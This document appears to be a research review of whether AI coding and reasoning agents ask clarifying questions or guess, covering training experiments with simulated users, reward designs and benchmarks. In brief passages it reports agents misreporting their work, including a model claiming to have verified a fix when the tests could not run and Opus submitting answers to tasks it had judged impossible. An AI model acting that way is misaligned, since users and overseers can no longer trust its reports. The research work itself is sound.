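Prompting can produce some of the improvement without any training. Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, and the share of unanswerable questions that the untrained 3-billion-parameter model declined rose from 9% to 59%. It correctly identified what was missing in 44% of cases. A 7-billion-parameter model declined no more often than before, but its rate of correctly identifying what was missing rose from 2% to 37%. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt listing situations that call for abstention raised the abstention rate in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless refusals. They doubt that it fixes the underlying problem. Still, a product's instructions are this kind of prompt, so the result supports the view that a harness can change what users see.

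The maths experiment is a little odd, then, because every question told the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know, yet this had little effect. One explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that the model learned to ignore this instruction because it appeared throughout training and following it never earned a reward. The model would not have learned to ignore a new instruction, or an example showing what to do. If so, developers should worry about instructions that earn nothing when followed in training, such as an invitation to ask questions in a coding harness where nobody is there to answer.

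### From declining a problem to asking a user

According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, most agent training uses a similar reward based on test suites. So the basic effect probably appears in agents too, at least where the training pool contains hard problems and no gaps.

Declining and asking are different skills, though. A model that declines a maths problem is finished and gets its full score, while a model that asks has to pick the right question and then use the reply. When Liang and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, reinforcement learning alone still taught the model to decline 65% of unanswerable questions, but it correctly identified what was missing in under 9%. A developer who restored abstention this way could get an agent that stops work but can't say what it needs.

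A maths problem also contains all the information the model will get, whereas a coding agent has to judge whether it could find the missing detail in the project. None of these experiments measures whether training changes that judgement. Liang and colleagues deliberately left out vague requests, which are a large part of what users of agents need to clarify.

Most of the training experiments also used small models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model responded to the remedy quite differently from the rest. Scale alone doesn't seem to make models more cautious, since Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained correctly on 66%, 64% and 68% of the AbstentionBench questions. But leading commercial models go through much more training of every kind. The one commercial reasoning model in that test, OpenAI's o1, abstained correctly on 66%,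 close to the 69% of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. This is weak evidence that a developer can train a model to reason without making it much less likely to abstain, because the two models may differ in many ways besides reasoning training.

The experiment that would bear directly on products is to train an agent on tasks with no user, then give it a user and count its questions. A non-exhaustive search of recent preprints found no study that does this. Researchers have more often included a simulated user in the training.

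## Training experiments that put a simulated user in the loop

When someone answers questions during training, asking can earn reward, and in the parser bug example it becomes a better choice than guessing. At least four experiments have trained models this way, with a language model playing the user. In all four, the trained models asked more useful questions, which supports part of the separate-training claim. The experiments provide less evidence about whether training without a user does harm, although one came close to testing this.

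### Three rewards and a user who answers

Sun and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. They trained Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model from ByteDance, on two kinds of task. In the coding task, the agent reads a bug report and names the functions a programmer would need to edit. In the search task, it answers a hard question by searching a collection of documents.

A language model first rewrote each request to be vague, keeping at most one key detail. The average coding request shrank from 194 words to 11. GPT-5-Nano then played the user with access to the original request, and the agent could question it through a dedicated tool. Each simulated user also had one of 20 stated preferences about questions, such as wanting them short, in multiple-choice form, or not at all. Training used 12 of these preferences, and the researchers kept the other eight for testing. For every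 12 vague versions of a task, the training data included one precise version.

The reward for each attempt was the sum of three parts:

- **Task:** the score for the result itself, between 0 and 1.
- **Question quality:** a bonus of 0.05 if every question was low-effort for the user, minus 0.1 for each question the user could not or would not answer, and minus 0.5 for each high-effort question.
- **Preferences:** a bonus of 0.05 if the agent fully respected the user's preference, minus a deduction that depended on the preference. A user who wanted no questions deducted a full point if the agent asked any.

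A question is low-effort if the original request contains the answer, and high-effort if the user would have to look for it elsewhere. In the parser example, "Which value should it return?" would be low-effort if the full report named the value. "Which other functions rely on this parser?" would be high-effort, because the user would have to search the code.

The bonuses are tiny compared with the task score. The training formula also limits each attempt's total to between 0 and 1, so the bonuses add nothing to an attempt that already scores 1. With most users, then, asking raises the agent's total mainly because the answers help it do the task. The deductions mainly affect which questions it asks.

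### What changed when the agent was paid only for the task

Sun and colleagues trained further versions of the agent with one or two parts of the reward removed, to see what each part contributed. They tested all of them on vague requests, with a user available. In the table below, question quality is the share of tasks that required only low effort from the user. A vague task that the agent got wrong without asking anything counted as high effort, because the user would have to find and fix the mistake. The preference score covers only tasks on which the agent asked at least one question.

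| Model | Coding: task score | Coding: question quality | Coding: preferences followed | Search: task score | Search: question quality | Search: preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 | 18.20 | 37.60 | 64.76 |
| All three rewards | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 | 26.63 | 47.69 | 76.85 |
| No question-quality reward | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 | 23.00 | 44.79 | 77.18 |
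| No preference reward | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 | 26.60 | 47.42 | 55.48 |
| Task reward only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 | 25.45 | 39.60 | 48.21 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that "optimizing the agent only for task-oriented goals harms interaction ability". The last row supports this for the preference score, which fell by about 12 points on coding and 17 on search, but not for question quality, which fell by 1.25 points on coding and rose by 2.00 on search. They also describe a notable decline in both measures during task-only training. The question-quality score may have risen early and then dropped back, but it ended almost where it began.

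So task-only training left the quality of the agent's questions roughly unchanged and made it worse at respecting how users wanted to be asked. For example, one of the test preferences was for questions written in JSON, a data format. The model followed this preference every time before training, a score of 1.00, but a version trained without the preference reward scored only 0.30, even though the JSON preference never appeared in training. This resembles the suspicion raised by the maths experiment, that a model learns to ignore instructions when following them earns no reward, although a formatting rule is very different from an invitation to ask questions.

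### More questions, and worse ones

When Sun and colleagues dropped the question-quality reward, the agent asked more and more questions as training continued, and a growing number were high-effort or impossible for the user to answer. They describe this agent as lazy because it relied on the user for information it could have found itself. The result contradicts a simple reading of the carry-over claim, under which an agent rewarded only for results should ask less.

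In preliminary tests of the reward, an agent with neither the bonus nor the deductions asked 4.65 questions per task, and about half of them were good. With only the deductions, it asked 0.81 questions per task, and 90% were good. With both, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good.

This makes sense because the simulated user always answered and, without deductions, asking didn't lower the agent's reward. High-effort questions may even help the agent most, since the answers contain information that the original request didn't. Rewarding only the result therefore discourages questions when nobody answers and encourages too many when somebody always does. If non-interactive training causes a problem, it comes more from the missing user than from the test-based score.

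It also limits what we can learn about benchmarks from the table. The researchers appear to have removed rewards and kept the user, so even the "task reward only" model had someone to ask during training, quite unlike a model in SWE-bench-style training. And an agent can get a bad question-quality score either by pestering the user or by silently guessing wrong, so the score can't distinguish between these opposite faults.

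### When the trained agent asks

Training with all three rewards raised the agent's ask rate from 50% to 100% on vague coding requests and from 51% to 85% on vague search requests. The rate stayed low on precise requests, which is encouraging because it means the agent did not learn to ask every time.

However, the model could have learned to ask whenever a request was short, which is a simpler explanation than good judgement. A vague coding request had 11 words and a precise one had 194. The experiment had no long requests that omit one crucial detail or short ones that omit nothing, though users of real products write both. The definition of a low-effort question is also generous, because it includes questions the agent could have answered by reading the code.

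The habit of asking questions carried over from naming functions to fixing bugs. Sun and colleagues tested the model trained on the naming task on 100 full SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which it had to edit the code and pass the tests. On vague versions of these tasks, the number of questions per task rose from about 0.10 to 1.8, and the success rate rose from 0.29 to about 0.36.

Before training, the same model asked about 0.5 questions per task when it only had to name functions, and about a fifth as many when it could edit files and run tests. The second task looks more like a coding benchmark, so the familiar format may have triggered a habit of working alone, which would support the carry-over claim. Or the model may simply have had more to try before it needed help. The two tasks differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

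On the precise versions of the full tasks, success fell from 0.558 to about 0.530. This drop of roughly three tasks in 100 could easily be chance, and on the easier naming task the trained model also improved on precise requests. But a developer who looked only at the standard benchmark would see a small loss and miss the gain on vague requests.

### What 33 people thought of it

Sun and colleagues also had 33 people work with three agents whose names were hidden: GPT-5, the original Seed-OSS model and the trained version. Participants could answer the agent's questions and inspect its code changes, and they filled in a questionnaire after each task.

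According to the researchers' summary of the comments, the original model asked inconsistently and often started coding too early. GPT-5 asked relevant questions in many cases but sometimes asked none. The trained model frequently asked for clarification, so the change was apparent to people and not only in simulation.

Participants complained that some of the trained model's questions were too general, too numerous or repeated. The model sometimes kept asking for a detail the user couldn't supply. In training, the simulated user could also reply "I don't know", and the reward deducted 0.1 for each question that got this answer, but the penalty was apparently not enough to teach the model to move on. Participants also noticed faults unrelated to asking, such as the model claiming to have verified a fix when the tests could not run.

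This is useful evidence that the training helps real users, but it was a small study of paid participants. The comments mention bugs in large public projects such as Django and Astropy. Someone fixing their own software knows different things than these participants and cares more about the answer.

### The models trained with nobody to ask

One part of the work came very close to the experiment needed to resolve the dispute. To measure how much interaction helps, Sun and colleagues trained the same model on the coding task under three conditions: precise requests with no user, vague requests with no user, and vague requests with a user and all three rewards. In the first two conditions, they trained the model on the task score alone, much as a developer would with a non-interactive benchmark.

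They then compared how well each model named the right functions. Without a simulated user, the score was 44.11 on vague requests and 64.50 on precise ones. The paper's introduction presents this difference as the gain from interaction, but the results section describes it as the gap between vague and precise requests. Letting the model ask questions did not improve its score on vague requests before training, but the score improved a great deal after training with a user.

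The researchers did not report how the two models trained without a user behaved when one became available. They already had a model trained only on precise tasks, one trained only on vague tasks, the original model for comparison, and a simulated user, so they needed only to give each model the question tool and count its questions. The model trained on vague tasks would have been especially informative, because it was trained entirely on tasks where it had to guess at missing information.

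The experiment shows that training with a simulated user raises the ask rate, but it doesn't show whether training without one lowers it. A model might start with a weak habit of asking that training on coding tasks alone doesn't change, and still improve a lot when trained with a user.

### Paying for questions, whatever happens to the task

Trinh and colleagues trained a model on HiL-Bench, their benchmark of coding and database tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. Each task usually contains three to five such gaps, and the agent discovers most of them only after starting work. The agent can send questions to a simulated user, which returns the missing detail if the question is about a gap recorded for that task and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

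They used Qwen3 32B, an open model, and trained it separately on each kind of task, with 120 tasks for training and 30 held back for testing. The reward was

*0.3 × useful questions − 0.1 × useless questions + share of gaps found*

A question that repeats an earlier successful one counts as useless. If a task has four gaps and the agent asks five questions, three of which each uncover a different gap, it earns 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45. An agent that asks nothing, guesses all four details correctly and passes every test earns 0. An agent that asks four questions, each uncovering a different gap, earns 2.2, the maximum for that task, even if it then writes no code.

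This is the reverse of SWE-bench scoring because it rewards questions and ignores results. It also favors asking even when a question will probably miss. With four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.3 plus 0.25 and a miss subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected score if the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. A busy user might prefer the agent to be surer than that before asking.

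On the held-back tasks, the trained model found more of the gaps and wasted fewer questions in both domains. It also solved more tasks, although it wasn't rewarded for solving them. This is partly because Trinh and colleagues built the tasks so that an agent can pass only by resolving every gap. The improvement wasn't guaranteed, though, because an agent can detect gaps well and still fail to turn the answers into a correct solution, as Scale Labs points out in its notes on the benchmark's results.

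A model trained only on database tasks asked better questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller than from training on the same kind of task. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it cannot resolve alone.

That may be right, but in both domains the agent had the same question tool, the same simulated user answered, and every task contained several gaps. A model could do better in the second domain just by learning that this tool is worth using and that specific questions work better than broad ones. That would still be useful in a product with a similar tool. To show that the model had learned when to ask, the researchers would also have to test it on tasks with no missing information, where it should ask nothing, and they don't report such a test after training. They also held back only 30 tasks,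 so a single task moves the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

### Leaving the questions to a second model

A developer does not have to retrain the coding model. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model solely to write questions before the work begins. A simulated user answers them using the full bug report, and the answers go to an unmodified coding agent, again based on Seed-OSS-36B.

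They first estimated which missing details hurt the coding agent most. They removed different kinds of information from SWE-bench issues and ran the agent on 700 of the shortened versions, where its success rate dropped from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then used Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing credit among contributors, to score each kind of information. Descriptions of the error scored highest, ahead of details about how to implement the fix, and the expected behavior scored lower. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order is uncertain.

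Those estimates became part of the reward. The question-writing model first imitated 3,000 examples, then went through reinforcement learning on 1,000 more. Its reward was the average of four scores, for questions that

- did not ask for something the report already said,
- were specific to the issue and different from one another,
- had an answer in the full report, and
- asked for the kinds of information that mattered most.

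A set of questions that failed an early check earned no reward from later checks. The researchers left task success out of the reward because measuring it would mean running the coding agent for up to 30 steps for each set of questions.

On 250 shortened issues that the model had not trained on, the results were as follows.

| Who asks the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
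| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent gets the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The small model solved about as many issues as GPT-5 (three more out of 250) while asking 41% fewer questions. It did so largely by asking about different things. About 26% of its questions concerned the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

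It is less clear why the training worked. Only a little over a third of the trained model's questions had an answer in the full report, almost the same share as for GPT-5. After imitation alone, the small model scored about as well as GPT-5 on answerability and relevance, yet the coding agent solved just 24.2% of tasks with its help. The small model asked only 1.5 questions per task at that stage, so the number of questions probably mattered too. Removing the answerability check from the reward cut success to 24.4%, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute to useless questions cluttering the agent's context. That may be right, but the measured share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a drop to explain a 12-point loss.

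This design completely separates asking questions from coding. The developer can train the coding model on any number of non-interactive tasks, and the product will still ask questions because a separate question-writing model asks them. If products worked this way, the coding model's habits would matter much less. They would still matter, though, because the questions come in a single round before any work starts. If the coding agent discovers halfway through the parser fix that two modules expect different fallback values, the question-writing model won't ask the user about it. The test also included only underspecified issues, so it doesn't show how often the question-writing model would interrupt someone whose request was already complete.

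A smaller experiment outside programming supports the same conclusion. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to clarify requests in booking conversations, such as those for a hotel and then a restaurant. The share of bookings completed rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8, even with the extra questions. The reward was based on the format and quality of the questions, not on whether the booking succeeded.

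Acikgoz and colleagues did not penalize needless questions, and they gave an attempt the full format score only if it contained a question. They acknowledge that this could encourage pestering in other settings. They also drew the training and test conversations from the same part of one dataset, so the gain on unfamiliar requests may be smaller. A simpler method, which showed the model pairs of conversations with and without clarification, did nearly as well at 45.7%, so developers may not need elaborate rewards to teach a model to ask for clarification.

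### How much this helps the separate-training claim

In these settings, teaching a model to ask took little training. Sun and colleagues used 200 training steps, Trinh and colleagues used 120 tasks per domain, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues used about 4,000 examples and a small model. The only measured loss on a standard coding benchmark was about three tasks in 100. These experiments show no sign of a deep conflict between solving tasks and asking questions, and a developer who wanted an agent that asks could probably train one.

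Academic experiments can show that this training method is available, but not whether developers use it. Trinh and colleagues assert that current training pipelines reward finished tasks and human preferences, and that neither reward penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. However, they give no evidence about companies' internal practices, and Anthropic says it trains on ambiguous scenarios.

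These experiments also don't show how long a model would keep asking questions if its training continued without a user. In each one, the researchers taught the model to ask in the final stage of training and tested it straight away. A company might instead alternate between coding tasks and conversation, or finish with a long run of coding tasks because those improve the scores it reports.

The simulated users are the weakest part of the evidence. They always reply immediately and have a complete written description of what they want, whereas many real users only discover what they want when they see a result. The choice of simulator can also change how annoying a model seems. When Sun and colleagues tested their trained coding model with five simulated users, its question-quality score ranged from 74.85 with GPT-4o to 89.45 with GPT-5, although its task score varied by less than four points.

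The penalties for asking questions were also artificial. Sun and colleagues chose the deductions of 0.1 and 0.5 by trying values until the agent asked a sensible number of questions, rather than deriving them from real people's time or patience. A model trained this way learns the researchers' estimate of when an interruption is worthwhile. A developer with records of real users answering, ignoring or cancelling questions could set the penalties much better.

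## Tests of released models with someone available to answer

Most of the training experiments used small open models. Researchers have also tested the models that companies release by giving them incomplete tasks and a simulated user, then counting their questions. These tests cover both ability, meaning how well an agent finds out what it needs when its instructions require it to ask, and inclination, meaning whether it asks when asking is optional. The carry-over claim is mainly about inclination. A model can be good at asking and still never ask, as happened with one strong coding model in an early test.

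### Optional and compulsory questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues published the first version of Ambig-SWE in February 2025, so most of the models it tested are now old, though a later version added Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, keeping the technical terms but dropping most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full issue and a list of the files that needed changes. It said so when it didn't have the information a model asked for.

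In one experiment, the agent randomly received either the full or the shortened issue and could ask questions. A neutral prompt said that it could ask if anything was unclear, while a strong prompt said that asking was critical to success. The researchers checked whether the agent asked a question within the first three turns.

| Model | Short issue, did not ask: neutral prompt | Short issue, did not ask: strong prompt | Full issue, asked anyway: neutral prompt | Full issue, asked anyway: strong prompt |
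|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Encouraging the models to ask questions changed how often most of them asked, but did not improve their judgement about when to ask. With encouragement, Llama asked about nearly every issue, whether or not it was complete, while Deepseek asked less often. Only Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds under the strong prompt: asking about complete issues and failing to ask about incomplete ones.

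The comparison between Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder is the most useful one here because the two models perform about equally well on ordinary SWE-bench. Under the strong prompt, Sonnet 4 asked questions about 82% of the shortened issues and Qwen asked about none. But Qwen was able to ask when required to. In another experiment, the prompt made questions compulsory, and Qwen asked six per task to Sonnet 4's four. By one of the study's two measures, Qwen's questions drew out more information than any other model's.

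Even when the user told Qwen which files to change, it often searched the code for them again. It solved 52% of the tasks where it obtained the file locations from the user and 55% of those where it didn't. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that it was following a fixed routine for SWE-bench-style issues. Training on non-interactive coding tasks could have taught it that routine, but other companies train on such tasks too, and their models did ask questions, so the tasks alone can't explain Qwen's behavior.

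Answers compensated for much of the missing detail. When the models had to ask questions, Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many shortened issues as full ones. The figure was up to 80% for Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, and between 50% and 60% for Deepseek and Llama.

### Gaps that appear during the work

A shortened bug report is visibly short, so an agent could decide to ask before opening any files. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues hid the gaps more carefully. Half of its 300 tasks are coding tasks adapted from SWE-Bench Pro, and the other half come from BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent turns an English question into a database query. Human annotators put 1,131 gaps into these tasks, of which 42% are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick".

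To check that most of the gaps become apparent only during the work, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the database tasks and the question tool but no access to the database. It found 11% of the gaps by asking, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore do badly on this benchmark, even if it is willing to ask.

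The question score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that address a gap) and recall (the share of gaps that its questions resolve).

*Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, it would have scored 80%. An agent that asks only one question, and resolves a gap with it, has 100% precision but 20% recall, so it scores 33%. The formula gives precision and recall equal weight, which is debatable, because a wrong guess can do the user far more harm than a wasted question.

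In the results below, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps found | Questions on target | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
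| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

In the paper's text, the best scores with the question tool are 38% on database tasks and 12% on coding tasks, but these figures don't match the paper's table. The table is probably right, since it agrees with the longer leaderboard in the appendix.

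That leaderboard also includes newer models. One of them, GPT-5.5, found 55% of the gaps in the coding tasks and solved 32% of the tasks, whereas GPT-5.4 found 27% and solved 1%. A developer's models can evidently get much better at asking from one version to the next. Scores are higher still on the online leaderboard kept by Scale Labs, where Muse Wonder 1.0 is first with 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra is third with 65.32. No model in the paper exceeded 29% on tasks solved or 53% on Ask-F1 over the whole benchmark. The claim in the paper's abstract that every leading model has a large gap in judgement describes the models of early 2026.

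### Similar skill, different asking

On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 score less than five points apart when they have full information. When information was missing, Codex found 14% of the gaps and Opus found 61%. Their questions were about equally well aimed, but Opus found more because it asked more questions, averaging 4.5 per task to Codex's one. Both ran in the same agent software with the same question tool, so different product instructions can't explain the result.

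This is evidence against a fixed link between benchmark skill and asking. If skill at fully specified tasks determined how readily a model asks, two models this close in skill should not differ more than fourfold in the gaps they find. Qwen 3 Coder and Sonnet 4 are a second such pair.

Skill and asking may still be related. On both kinds of task, the models that solved more with full information also found more of the gaps, though the two OpenAI models tied on skill. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that top models could solve about 85% of the time with full information, which narrows the differences between the models' scores. Codex and Opus might differ more in skill on harder tasks.

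The comparison also doesn't show why Codex asks less. OpenAI may have trained it more heavily on tasks with nobody to ask, which would fit the carry-over claim. Or Anthropic's separate training on ambiguous requests may have made Opus unusually willing to ask. Either explanation fits, because the models differ in their data, their conversational training and much else. The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is slightly better evidence because one company made both, but OpenAI will have changed many things between them.

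A single model's skill at asking can vary by task. On database tasks, 54% of Opus's questions were about missing information, compared with only 26% on coding tasks, where its Ask-F1 was the lowest of the four models.

Models can also notice a gap without acting on it. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures, and found that Opus sometimes wrote that a database task was impossible and submitted an answer anyway. In runs with nobody to ask, they report this kind of behavior in nine of Opus's 20 alignment failures (45%), a category that covers pursuing the wrong goal or making things up. When Opus had the question tool, it was still eight out of 20. The samples are tiny, but the behavior resembles what happened with the maths problems, where reasoning models noticed that information was missing and carried on.

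### Agents that must ask first

*SWE-Clar*, from October 2026, instructs the agent to clarify the important details with a simulated client before writing any code, so the agent doesn't choose whether to ask. It can ask as many questions as it likes until it starts building, after which the client is unavailable. The 100 tasks are based on software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000.

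Two copies of the agent then continue from the same conversation. One builds the software, which must pass every acceptance test. The other answers about five questions per task on what the client wants. A language model grades the answers, and the average grade is the clarification score.

Of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks (67%) and GLM-5.3 Flash passed the fewest (39%). The clarification scores ranged from 71.8% to 87.5% and correlated strongly with the pass rates (0.89).

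That seems to conflict with HiL-Bench, where models of similar skill asked so differently, but the two benchmarks probably test different things. When the instructions require questions, a model's inclination to ask hardly matters. Its score then depends on understanding the client and keeping track of requirements, which a good programmer also needs to do. An agent can also earn part of the clarification score without asking, by working out some answers from the files it has. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41% with no client. So the correlation is good evidence that working out what a client wants goes along with being able to build it, at least across these nine models, but not that the models would have asked without the instruction.

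Both models passed far more tasks after questioning a client. Luna passed 6% of the tasks with no client, 49% after questioning one, and 75% when given the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%, respectively.

Much of the remaining shortfall comes from the models stopping their questions too soon. On average, they ended the conversation with only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements fully disclosed, although the number of questions was unlimited. An instruction to ask evidently gets the agent to start asking but doesn't ensure that it asks enough. The simulated client may have made this harder, because it answered only what the agent asked, whereas a real client might volunteer the rest.

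When the two smaller models could keep questioning the client while they coded, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. *SWE-Clar* suggests that the agents mixed up new answers with assumptions they had already built on. This is a problem for treating HiL-Bench as the model of good behavior, since most of its gaps can only be found partway through. The best time to ask probably depends on whether the agent can see the gap before it starts.

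### What a question costs the user

A test that rewards finding every gap will favor an agent that asks constantly. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at how much each question helps and whether a model asks less when the user is busy. They made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks by removing one or two details from each, then ran agents on them to find out whether the missing details mattered. The agents always failed on some versions, had mixed results on others, and reliably worked out the missing details on the rest.

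The share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question depended heavily on the kind of work.

| Model | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Coding (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

The drop on coding tasks is what we would expect if the carry-over claim were true, because repository tasks with automatic tests are the classic non-interactive format. A more innocent explanation is that the missing details mattered less on these tasks. With nobody to ask, the models still solved 69% to 79% of the incomplete coding tasks, but only 39% to 46% of the tool-use tasks. (Opus 4.5, which isn't in the table, solved 47% of the tool-use tasks.) I don't think this fully explains the drop, though, because there were useful questions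 Sonnet 4.5 could have asked. It rarely asked on the coding tasks and stayed at 79% solved, while GPT-5.2 kept asking and went from 69% to 91%.

GPT-5.2 takes more of the user's time than Sonnet 4.5 to get the same improvement. On the tool-use tasks, both models' success rates were 32 percentage points higher with a user than without, but Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question. A language model that reviewed the questions flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of the attempts where it asked questions.

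To make asking seem more or less of a burden, Pu and colleagues added a note about the user to Sonnet 4.5's instructions. They ran the model 300 times on the tool-use tasks with each version of the instructions. The gain below is the increase in its average partial-credit score over having no user.

| What the note said about the user | Questions asked | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting in the session, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
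| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| (No note) | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

The model also asked more often when the missing detail mattered more. It averaged 0.99 questions per attempt when the detail was essential and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the detail was harmless and the user was busy. One added note was enough to produce roughly the behavior that the decision rule calls for.

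Pu and colleagues don't put a value on the user's time, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much the questions helped. With the busy user, the model asked 124 questions over 300 attempts, which raised its total score by the equivalent of about 50 tasks, or 0.4 of a task per question. It asked the waiting user 142 more questions, which added the equivalent of about 27 more tasks, or 0.2 of a task each. The parser example deducted 0.05 per question, and at that rate even the extra questions would be worth asking. A busy executive might set the deduction much higher.

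### Rankings with and without a user

The choice of format would matter less if one-shot scores predicted how well models work with people. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using ten models and three collections of programming problems. They cut each problem to a one-sentence summary. The model wrote a program, a simulated user commented on it, and the model tried again, up to five times.

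The models often ranked differently than they did on the ordinary test. On LiveCodeBench, one of the three collections, some models moved four places. The best models mostly stayed near the top, and the weaker ones moved more. A developer who picks a model by its one-shot score could therefore pick the wrong one for interactive use, though among the top models the mistake would probably be small.

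The experiment has limited bearing on asking, because the user commented whether or not the model had asked anything. It tests how well a model uses corrections, which are the main alternative to clarifying questions in a product. The simulated user was also more helpful than most real ones, because it could see the correct solution. On one collection, programs passed 43% of the tests after the user commented on the code, compared with 34% when the models had the complete problem and no comments.

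### How the tests are built

In all these benchmarks, somebody removes information on purpose, and real users may leave out different things. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened issues with real vague ones, the real ones contained more code snippets, error messages, steps to reproduce the bug and unfinished sentences. The artificial gaps should therefore be easier to notice, so it is more worrying that models missed them. But a model that asks whenever a report looks bare might not notice one missing value in a long, detailed report. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could lower agents' performance more than deleting it, because the agents confidently assumed they knew which file was meant.

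*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) offers some evidence that artificially vague programming requests can sound natural. Two experts rated 50 of them for naturalness without knowing where they came from. The average was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for real questions from the programming site StackOverflow, a difference that was not statistically significant. With two raters and 50 requests, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The ratings also don't show whether real people omit the facts missing from these requests.

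Some models may already know the missing details. Ambig-SWE uses public issues, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues noticed that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in the gaps correctly from its own knowledge. If it remembered the original bug, some of its failures to ask were reasonable. Memory can't explain all of them, since the model solved significantly more issues when it got answers from the user.

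The scoring of questions is another weak point, especially in HiL-Bench. The language model that judges the questions rejects any that aren't about a gap on the recorded list, even if a real colleague would gladly discuss them, and the agent's precision falls. A question that covers two gaps gets credit for one, and a broad question may get none. In a check against human labels, the judge rejected 9% of the valid questions, while 3% of the questions it accepted were invalid. Trinh and colleagues consider rejecting a valid question the more damaging error. An agent that gets the reply "irrelevant question" to a sensible question might also reasonably conclude that further questions are pointless.

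Selection matters even more for the size of the effects. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking. They also rejected any gap with a common default, such as three retries or port 8080, because an experienced developer could guess it. The fall from 91% solved to 39% therefore applies to tasks where guessing is nearly hopeless. The same loss is unlikely in everyday work, where a convention in the code often supplies the answer. The selection distorts comparisons between models less, because it applied to all of them.

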